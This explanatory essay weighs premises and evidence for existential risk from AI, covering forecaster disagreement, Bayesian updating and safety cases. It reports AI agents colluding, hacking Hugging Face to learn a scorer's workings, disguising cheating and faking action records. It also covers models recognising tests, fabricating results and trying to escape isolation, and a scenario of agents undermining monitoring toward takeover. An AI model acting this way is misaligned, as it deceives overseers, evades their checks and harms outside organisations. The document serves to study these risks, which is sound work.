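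There is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers even when the question is a good one. Suppose both sides give a warning event a 50% chance. The concerned person's credence in catastrophe is 20%, and would rise to 30% if the event happened and fall to 10% if it didn't. The sceptic's credence is 1%, and would rise to 1.8% or fall to 0.2%. Both would learn a lot, but the expected gap between them would stay the same. The gap is 19 points now, and would grow to 28.2 if the event happened or shrink to 9.8 if it didn't, which averages to 19.

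If two people agree on the chance of an event, and the same person would remain more worried whatever the outcome, then learning the outcome should not be expected to bring them closer together. For that, they need to disagree about how likely the event is and agree, at least roughly, about what it would mean. No question the project examined could explain most of the groups' disagreement about 2100, because the groups did not disagree enough about events before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if a single question could settle so much, people would already disagree less.

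The groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main influence on the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about when it would become dangerous and how severe the harm must be to count.

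The remaining differences were about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These differences came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and they put more trust than the sceptics did in theoretical arguments with several steps.

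The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader who compared the summaries was less convinced, because the concerned group's own summary began with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. Soares makes the same claim about survival, and it affects how one should combine all the other probabilities. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

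### Extracting premises from interviews

Most people in the public debate never assign probabilities to numbered premises. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to work out the premises behind what guests had said on the Lex Fridman podcast, where AI researchers and executives often talk for two or three hours. Their method has four main steps:

1. Language models divide each transcript into topics and summarise what the guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
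2. Two models separately list the guest's conclusions, the premises for each, and the links between them, including unstated premises that the argument needs. A third model compares the two lists and chooses or combines them.
3. The models label each premise as factual, forecast, causal, definitional or evaluative.
4. They compare every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one and look for the "root divergence", a disagreement that does not depend on an earlier one.

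In one example, the models extracted an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence leading to human extinction is implausible. His premises included that human-level AI will arrive gradually, that intelligence does not inherently bring a desire to dominate, that people can control AI behaviour through design, and that safety measures will improve along with AI, as they did for jet engines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can adequately control the risks of superintelligent AI. LeCun's premise about design directly contradicts this conclusion, so asking each of them for their reasons on that point is a natural place to start.

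The example also shows that the models' added premises and labels need checking. The models completed LeCun's argument by adding the premise that scenarios based on false assumptions are implausible. This premise is doubtful, since catastrophe could come about gradually, or without any desire to dominate. The models also labelled "intelligence does not inherently lead to a desire for domination" as factual, although the researchers define claims that one thing leads to another as causal. Any statistics about types of premise depend on many such labels.

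In the first version of the study, from December 2025, the models found 1,072 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk. Causal premises were the source of 37% of the disagreements, forecasts of 27%, and moral premises of only about 1%, although the baseline share of moral premises was 15%. Truong and colleagues concluded that values play little part in the dispute. But in a revision from September 2026, with newer models and more episodes, evaluative premises accounted for 11%. Causal premises were still the most common source, at 40%, so the main finding held, but the claim about values now looks too strong. The pairs are also not independent evidence, because each argument appears in many of them.

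According to Truong and colleagues, most of the causal disputes depend on whether people can design AI to behave as they want or whether it develops properties its designers cannot foresee. They think researchers could test some of these disputes, such as whether regulation works, but that others, such as whether the risk is inherent in advanced AI, rest on assumptions that evidence can do little to change.

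Two doctoral students checked the 200 arguments extracted from 30 summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests that the extraction was reliable, but language models also wrote the summaries, so comparing an argument with its summary would not reveal anything the summary had left out.

### Asking language models for a single number

Language models can also give their own estimates. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

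More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best guesses but raised the upper end of their stated uncertainty ranges.

This agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had thought about the question separately. Kauk thinks the answers are probably not independent judgments, because models learn from overlapping texts, including published surveys of experts, and developers train them to answer in particular ways. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations.

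Kauk asked each model for one overall number, so the answers can't be compared premise by premise. Kauk also asked for the most likely cause, and 88% of answers chose loss of control over AI. But an answer of 10% might come from middling probabilities on most premises, like Levinstein's, or it might repeat a figure from a survey. Asking for Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities, in several orders and wordings, would help show whether the 10% comes from any reasoning, though it would not make the models' answers independent of each other.

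### When people still disagree

Finding a crux does not reliably bring people closer. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that they or their opponent changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in this last group learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem rather than a winner. These results may be too favourable, because the survey left out anyone whose collaboration had broken down.

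Commenters on the Institute's results debated why the concerned group relied on longer arguments, and whether this counts against it. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to history. The concerned group would then need longer arguments because of its position, not because it prefers them. Another replied that this was probably the right explanation, but that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that if a group of careful people with good records is not persuaded by one, it is probably not strong enough to be an exception. The reply is fair, because the difficulty of defending a position explains why the arguments for it are long but does not make them more likely to be right.

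Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters was more limited. He was not much moved by their written arguments, and he had already partly allowed for their lower figures because he expected many thoughtful people to give lower figures than his. Still, he recognised that he should lower his estimate at least somewhat, because he would have raised it if their numbers had been higher than his. Suppose his credence was 10%, he thought it 70% likely that their figures would be lower, and he would have gone up to 15% if they had been higher. To be consistent, he should go down to about 7.9% on learning that they were lower, since (0.7 × 7.9%) + (0.3 × 15%) is 10%. Someone who expects disagreement more confidently should change their mind less when it happens.

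The number of people on each side is weaker evidence than it seems. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If people partly follow their peers, 11 similar estimates are weaker evidence than 11 independent ones. This applies equally to the sceptical and concerned groups.

A crux can show what evidence would matter to each side even when it doesn't produce agreement. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without any such demonstrations. Most of the project's questions will be settled in 2030, and the answers will show whose short-term forecasts were better. The Institute leaves open how far anyone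 should trust the same people's forecasts for 2100 after that.

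## Testing premises against empirical evidence

How much a demonstration of dangerous capabilities should change our confidence in a premise depends on how likely the demonstration would be if the premise were true, compared with if it were false.

### From an observation to a new credence

Carlsmith gave 40% to his third premise, which is roughly that alignment is hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of incident has a 60% chance of happening within a year if alignment is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. If the incident happens, the new credence takes three steps to work out:

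1. Write the old credence as odds. A credence of 40% is 40 to 60, or 2 to 3.
2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. The odds become 4 to 3.
3. Turn the odds back into a credence. Four parts in seven is 57%.

If the other five credences stay fixed, the product of all six rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. If the year passes without an incident, the likelihood ratio is 40% to 70%, and the credence in premise 3 falls to 28%.

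But the other credences may change too, because the same incident can bear on several premises. If it frightens companies into being more careful, the credence in premise 4 (high-impact failures) might fall from 65% to 50%, making the product 5.6%, close to where it started. If companies carry on as before, that credence might rise to 75%, making the product 8.5%.

The likelihoods also depend on how the incident came to light. Suppose one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong if alignment is hard, and one in 10,000 if it is easy. A bad result from a single run would favour "hard" by ten to one. But if a company launches 50,000 agents, at least one bad run is more than 99% likely in either case, so hearing that one occurred is almost no evidence. The number of bad runs would be informative, since we would expect about 50 if alignment is hard and 5 if it is easy, but only to someone who knows how many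 agents ran.

Two observations with likelihood ratios of 2 combine to give a ratio of 4 only if they are independent both when the premise is true and when it is false. When hundreds of agents join an attack after reading each other's messages, their decisions are not independent, so together they are closer to one observation than to hundreds.

### The evidence in 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) assesses the main empirical claims behind Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. It draws on published work, a database of examples, and interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics.

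The evidence was strongest for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. An agent trained on a boat-racing game maximized its points by circling and crashing instead of finishing the race. Deployed systems had failed in this way too, though none of these failures was catastrophic. One healthcare system, trained to predict costs, rated Black patients as less sick than White patients who had fewer chronic illnesses, because unequal access to care had kept spending on Black patients low.

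Hadshar found weaker evidence that systems learn goals that fit their training but go wrong elsewhere. All the examples came from demonstrations, such as the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin. Researchers could also see only the behaviour, so they couldn't tell whether a system had learned a wrong goal or just a habit that looked like one.

Hadshar found demonstrations of power-seeking in toy environments but no convincing real-world example. Language models had produced text expressing a willingness to seek power, but she noted that they might simply be imitating their training data. She rated the theoretical case more highly, partly because of the theorems by Turner and colleagues, whose limits Thorstad describes. Overall, she called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

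She also suggested that the systems of 2023 might not have been capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. If so, the absence of power-seeking was about equally likely whether or not later systems would seek power, so it should not have reassured anyone much. But anyone who relied on this explanation should have expected the behaviour to appear as agents improved.

### The Hugging Face attack

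In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden code to prove it had succeeded, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

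Because of an oversight in the test, many of the agents involved had tasks that could not be completed as set. They soon found other ways to produce the codes, but they believed that the automated scorer would check how they had done it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This corrected an earlier account, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* cites OpenAI's finding that the scorer did not check how the agents got the codes, so the attack did not improve their results.

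The investigation had limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything it had not made public, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation after setting very restrictive terms.

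These limits matter more for the agents' motives than for the scale of the attack. The evidence on motives comes from the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, which may not be a full account. About one agent in five researched how to tamper with the records of its actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked actions. However, ITWeb reports that the agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they thought nobody was recording it. That makes the reasoning somewhat more believable.

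### Capability and incentives

Carlsmith's first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. They also found that leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents could do work that takes human experts days (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The two claims use different standards, since completing tasks reliably is harder than being able to complete them.

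The Hugging Face attack bears on all three parts of the APS definition. The agents planned over several days, and one of them coordinated the work of hundreds of others. They broke into a real company, though this does not show that they were better than the best human hackers. They also predicted how others would judge and react to their actions, but they were wrong on the point that mattered most to them. The attack does not prove that APS systems already exist. But premise 1 allows until 2070, and such results would be very surprising in 2026 if these systems were going to stay out of reach until then.

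If this evidence is ten times as likely if premise 1 is true as if it is false, Carlsmith's credence in the premise would rise from 65% to 95%, and the product of his credences would be 7.5% with nothing else changed. Wallace, the reviewer who gave the premise 10%, would go to 53%. The evidence should therefore matter most to people whose optimism depended on slow progress, and less to someone like Thorstad, who already gave the premise 75% and has other reasons for thinking the risk is low.

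The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. Bengio and colleagues say at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but most of that use could be ordinary conversation, which does not require a system to have plans of its own. What companies do with agents is better evidence. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told the same hearing that AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they are starting to train systems to do the whole research process. He left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He also gives a 50% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, but his point about code doesn't depend on that forecast.

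Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 was that collections of specialised tools might do the work instead of agents. Heavy use of agents that plan and carry out long tasks is evidence against this. It is weaker evidence that companies want strategic awareness, because a company might want an agent that can plan a software project without wanting one that understands how power over people would help it. Painter also testified that agents work so fast and produce so much that humans often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Companies that accept this arrangement must find the agents very useful.

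### Is alignment hard?

The July attack can be explained in several ways, and each makes some of METR's findings more likely than others:

| Finding | The agents misunderstood the rules | Each agent wanted only to pass its own task | The agents also wanted to help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Agents tried to disguise their cheating | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
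| Agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something | Unlikely | Less likely | Likely |

The findings are strong evidence against a misunderstanding, but choosing between the other two explanations is harder. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had not expected agents to make sacrifices for the group, but she reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that they often pressed each other to do so. However, some of the agents that took risks for the group thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose.

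A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful ways to do it. This reading is reasonable, but it doesn't make the attack less worrying, because instrumental convergence does not require unusual goals. The agents attacked Hugging Face because access might help them, not out of hostility. In Thorstad's terms, this is an example of Goal Pursuit, and it is the kind of real-world example that Hadshar could not find in 2023. It is very far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which would require the agents to pursue lasting power over humanity.

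Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* classifies the attack as reward hacking, a form of specification gaming, and lists conditions that encourage it: the task is difficult or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have many tools, and harm to outsiders does not affect the score. The July test met these conditions, or the agents acted as if it mostly did. Agents might behave badly under these conditions even if better tests and training could fix the problem fairly easily. A likelihood ratio of about two for "alignment is hard", as in the invented example, therefore seems more defensible than a ratio of ten.

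Other developers have had problems too. In May 2026, METR published a review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, such as by fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done. This makes it unlikely that the problem comes from one company's mistakes. The count does not show how common such behaviour is, because that would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

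Some incidents that developers have acknowledged are much weaker evidence. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced unauthorised access by their models to misconfigured tests that had been left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, a model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. The misconfiguration explains how the model could reach that company but not why it attacked. But if the model took the company to be part of the test, a well-aligned system might have done the same. OpenAI, by contrast, has attributed its own incident to misaligned behaviour, and its agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

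Premise 3 also requires the dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy. If testing exposes a system as dangerous and its developer holds it back, that system does not support the premise. Bengio and colleagues report that the situation has worsened since Hadshar's review, with models now more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time. If an unsafe model passes 30% of the time, a pass favours safety by about three to one. If the unsafe model can recognise the test and passes 80% of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.2 to one, and a pass is only weak evidence of safety.

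### Stated refusals

Thorstad offers contrary evidence from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting every living person with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad takes this to show that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploiting a badly worded goal.

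The exchange is good evidence against an older fear that a powerful system would take instructions literally because it could not tell what people meant. A system that could not tell would have been unlikely to give the right reasons for refusing.

A model's refusal is poor evidence about what it would do with real power, because developers train models to refuse such requests and a refusal is therefore likely whether or not the model would behave well. Suppose the chance of a refusal is 99% if alignment is easy and 95% if it is hard. After a refusal, a 40% credence that alignment is hard would fall only to 39%. Hadshar applied the same standard to statements that seemed alarming, pointing out that expressing a willingness to seek power is different from seeking it. Statements and actions also differed among the July agents, many of which correctly stated that the attack was out of scope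 and then joined it.

Refusals are stronger evidence when an agent has a real chance to act. ITWeb reports that a few of the July agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity looked malicious. These refusals support Thorstad's argument more than the conversation with GPT-4o does, but a few among hundreds of participants are still weak support. He also argued that examples of wrongly learned goals often involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error needed for catastrophe. The July agents included some of OpenAI's most advanced models, which weakens the first point, at least for misbehaviour in general, but the second still holds.

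### From incidents to catastrophe

Nothing observed so far satisfies premise 4, which requires deployed systems to cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Hugging Face found no unauthorised release and no effect on its public files, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their security or affected their websites. Even if the episode cost $100 million, an invented figure, it would take 10,000 such episodes to reach the threshold. The agents were also being tested, not used commercially. But the premise covers the period to 2070, so the lack of a trillion-dollar failure by 2026 is only slight evidence against it.

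How people respond to warnings provides indirect evidence. Carlsmith expected people to learn from smaller incidents, but thought it too optimistic to rely on this. Recognising a problem does not solve it, and a quick fix can make things worse. For example, punishing a system for lies that people detect may teach it to tell only lies they won't detect. Less cautious developers may also carry on despite warnings. Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change, which was still a growing problem when he wrote in 2021, although scientific consensus had begun to form in the 1980s.

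The record after July is mixed. OpenAI shut the agents down, brought in outside investigators and published its own report. But Tom's Guide reports that the company has conceded that signs in the weeks before the attack could have prompted an earlier response. The Senate hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents. Without that guarantee, further warnings are likely even if containment usually works. A few months is too short to judge whether people will learn from them.

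There is no direct evidence for premise 5, permanent disempowerment. ITWeb lists things the July agents did not do, such as earning money, holding funds or buying their own computing power. Every machine they used belonged to someone who could switch it off. This is not very reassuring, because the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Stopping them shows little about whether people could stop systems that did try to hide.

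Cotra is far more pessimistic. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months of the attack report, agents will probably be able to run their own hidden operation inside an AI company. She thinks they could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control its AI development, at a time when governments and militaries might depend on its systems.

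The attack is good evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale and for longer than a single agent runs. The rest of the argument has several more steps, each of which needs its own support. "Halfway" has no clear meaning without a scale, and the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones already taken. Her six-month forecast is more useful because people can check it, provided someone defines what counts as being capable of a hidden operation.

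Premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is partly normative, so incidents can do little to settle it. Thorstad mentions philosophers who might reject it because they think creating additional happy people does not make the world better, or because humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous. No experiment could refute the first view. But some reasons for optimism include empirical claims. One is that very intelligent systems will all come to have similar, good objectives. Carlsmith doubts this and points out that a system built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. Another is that the AI systems that replaced people would be conscious and have good lives. Nobody yet knows how to test that, and we would still have to decide whether their good lives could make up for an outcome that people did not choose.

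### The charge that the claims cannot be falsified

Critics sometimes complain that no observation could count against the case for existential risk from AI. Worried people treat misbehavior by AI systems as confirmation, and they explain good behavior by saying that the systems are too weak to be dangerous yet or clever enough to hide the danger.

One of Hadshar's interviewees described a related objection as the best they hear from very smart people. The objection is that the evidence is more speculative than what governments normally use to judge expensive policies, and that anyone who accepted such arguments would also have to believe many other strange claims. The interviewee agreed that this kind of evidence is weaker. Several interviewees also said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern, though one put the split at about 60% theory and 40% experiments.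 If the results so far played almost no part in forming someone's view, it is fair to ask which results would change it.

The complaint is justified against anyone who becomes more worried whatever happens. If an incident would raise a person's credence, the absence of one must lower it, as in the example, where it fell from 40% to 28%. The absence may be only weak evidence, but it can't support the same conclusion. Carlsmith's position is consistent with this rule. He expects fewer visible warnings as systems become more capable, *whether or not* they are aligned, because capable systems can better predict what people will detect. On that view, a quiet period is neither very reassuring nor a sign of danger. Cotra writes that the July attack may be the last clear warning before it is too late. If 2027 passes without another one, she can consistently say that this hardly changes her view,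 but not that it supports her view.

The reply that systems were too weak to show the behaviour is also legitimate if it leads to a prediction. People who attributed the lack of real-world power-seeking in 2023 to the systems' limits should have expected some from more capable agents, and it had appeared by 2026. The prediction was only a modest success, because people who expected only ordinary specification gaming could have predicted much of the same behaviour.

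The conclusion cannot be tested safely, since the decisive observation would be the catastrophe. Carlsmith partly gets around this by giving a date, 2070, which he chose so that many of his readers would live to see his claims confirmed or falsified. But surviving until 2071 would refute only the claim that a catastrophe was going to happen, not the claim that it had a 5% chance. Survival would test very pessimistic estimates much better than moderate ones. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% implies a 95% chance of survival, and a sceptic's estimate of 0.5% implies a 99.5% chance, so survival would favour the sceptic's estimate by a ratio of only about 1.05. It would favour the same estimate over that of Soares, who put the risk above 77%, by more than four to one.

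Some of the premises can be tested much sooner. A long halt in AI progress would count against premise 1. For premise 3, developers could give new agents impossible tasks and an apparent opportunity to cheat. If the agents almost always reported that the tasks were impossible, even in situations unlike their training, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than Carlsmith feared. The Decoder describes a proposal by METR for independent investigators to trace serious incidents to their causes in training, using the models involved and the training data. It would count against premise 3 if developers could remove a cause without the misbehaviour returning in another form, and for it if each fix only changed how the agents cheated.

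Testing a premise against evidence works best if people say in advance which results would count against it. Carlsmith admits his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market, and phrases such as "much harder" leave room to reinterpret an unfavorable result afterwards.

Sceptics' claim that people will always correct dangerous systems in time is also hard to test, because it is consistent with every incident that people contain, and the first clear counterexample might be a catastrophe. A sceptic could make the claim testable by stating, for example, how quickly a company should notice that a thousand of its agents are working together without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged its agents' activity eleven days after the first message on their main message board, and the company began shutting them down that day.

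## Safety cases: structured arguments about a particular system

A claim about oversight is easier to check if it concerns one system with one use and known monitors. A safety case joins such claims into an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the method has since spread to military aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

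### The parts of a safety case

Engineers begin with a top claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and the context in which they think it holds. Whether the claim is true can depend on that context. For example, a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The engineers then split the top claim into subclaims until each is specific enough to support directly with evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses two kinds of argument to join a claim to its subclaims. *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, which works only if the list of parts is complete. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, which works only if the two are alike. The template includes each of these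 assumptions next to the argument as a "side-claim", so that reviewers can challenge it.

A defeater is a reason why the evidence might not support the claim. Suppose someone concludes that a smoke alarm works because it sounded when they pressed the test button. One defeater is that the button may test only the siren, not the smoke sensor. They can respond by testing the alarm with real smoke, by claiming only that the siren works, or by recording the doubt and accepting it. Researchers have started using language models to search for defeaters, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) cites several such attempts.

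Two notations are common. *Claims, arguments and evidence* (CAE) is named after its three components. *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) calls these goals, strategies and solutions, and adds separate boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. A diagram in either notation looks like a fault tree, but its boxes contain claims that need support instead of possible failures. A neat diagram can still contain a bad argument, because using either notation doesn't guarantee that the subclaims are true or that they are enough to support the main claim.

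### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

Goemans and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model might be safe. It may be unable to do the harmful thing at all (inability), unable to do it because of the safeguards around it (control), or able to do it but reliably unwilling (trustworthiness). Their template is for an inability argument about cyberattacks. They chose inability because it is the simplest of the three, and because in 2024 developers were mostly relying on such arguments already, often without writing them down. The argument has five steps:

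1. *From all risks to cyber risk.* The overall objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Developers divide this into areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the template follows only the first.
2. *From cyber risk to kinds of attack.* Conventional attacks resemble past ones, so developers can list them and test for them. Nobody can list attacks that no one has thought of yet. For these, the developer provides evidence that it will monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case if any appear, and respond effectively.
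3. *From conventional attacks to threat scenarios.* Each scenario has an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Developers start with the scenarios that demand the least skill, on the assumption that a model too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
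4. *From scenarios to proxy tasks.* Nobody can let a model attack a real power grid, so developers use exercises such as "capture the flag", in which the model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Experts or experiments have to show that success at these tasks indicates real ability.
5. *From tasks to results.* The model attempts the tasks alone or under human supervision, or people attempt them with its help. A typical final claim is that the model scored no higher than an apprentice at finding vulnerabilities.

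If every step holds, a low score on the exercises supports the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" numerically, because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical level of risk. They also let others decide how much risk the model's benefits would justify. The top claim therefore contains a normative premise that test results can't support.

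### What breaks each link

| Link | What could break it |
|---|---|
| All risks to cyber risk | The list omits an area, or risks that are acceptable separately are too high together |
| Cyber risk to kinds of attack | The first new kind of attack does serious damage before anyone notices it |
| Attacks to threat scenarios | The model fails at something easy for people but succeeds at something hard |
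| Scenarios to proxy tasks | The exercises are unlike real attacks |
| Tasks to results | The testers do not bring out the model's full ability |

The third link relies on how people learn. Someone who can't do an apprentice's work is very unlikely to do an expert's. But AI systems have uneven abilities, as their trouble counting objects in a picture showed. Developers could reduce this doubt by also testing some scenarios that demand more skill.

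The last link depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, such as by giving it better instructions, more tools or extra training. A determined attacker may put more effort into this than the developer did, and may also make more attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. If testers let it try ten times, there is about a 90% chance that they will see only failures, while a criminal who lets it try a thousand times is almost certain to succeed. The testers' results, though accurate, would not support the claim that the model can't help the criminal.

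Tests can also miss failures that appear only in longer use. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that staff who tried a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. These were failures of behaviour rather than ability, but the tests again fell short because they did not resemble the way people used the model.

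### When the argument expires

An inability argument that was sound can become unsound if the next model is more capable or if someone gives the same model better tools. One precaution is to limit the top claim to a fixed period. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* limits its top claim to a deployment lifetime of one year. One reader asked whether this meant that the developer would withdraw or update the system after that, or whether it just made the argument easier. The question matters because the safety case no longer covers the system if it is still running after the year ends.

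OpenAI's recent models show how an inability argument can stop holding as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and in September it placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. OpenAI could then no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous. Under the template by Goemans and colleagues, such an argument would almost certainly have failed earlier, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were well beyond the level of an apprentice.

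The case for Astra therefore had to rest on safeguards and alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists three supports: monitoring to catch worrying behaviour, alignment to make such behaviour less likely, and security measures to limit what the model can reach. Each needs its own subclaims and has its own defeaters. For example, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is much faster than in July, when flagging the agents' activity took eleven days. But an attack might take less than an hour, and these time limits apply only after the monitoring system has noticed something.

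Evidence for alignment is also harder to find than evidence for inability. A model that fails a well-designed hacking test probably can't do the task, but one that behaves well in a test may have recognised the test. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI responds by relying mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. It now thinks frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. One defeater is that the next model may be better at escaping than the models that tested the barriers. When a model is used more widely and gains more access, the safety case depends more on alignment, so OpenAI needs better evidence of it by then.

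A company that builds on someone else's model faces further timing problems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a fictional robotics firm that uses an AI coding agent. It lists three challenges to the firm's claim that it can take the agent down in time: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capability during the period the case covers, and code already in shipped products, which would stay there after the agent was switched off.

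### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Their main objection is that most AI safety cases are about the decision to deploy. In aviation, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests are one part of the argument that it is safe. An AI developer that declares a finished model safe because tests found nothing wrong is relying on the tests alone.

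They also find faults in particular arguments. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim about new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence of monitoring, revision and response. The missing argument would have to be something like "if a new kind of attack appears, the developer will stop it before it does unacceptable harm". That is doubtful, because the first such attack might be the worst, and the diagram doesn't show that the case depends on this assumption.

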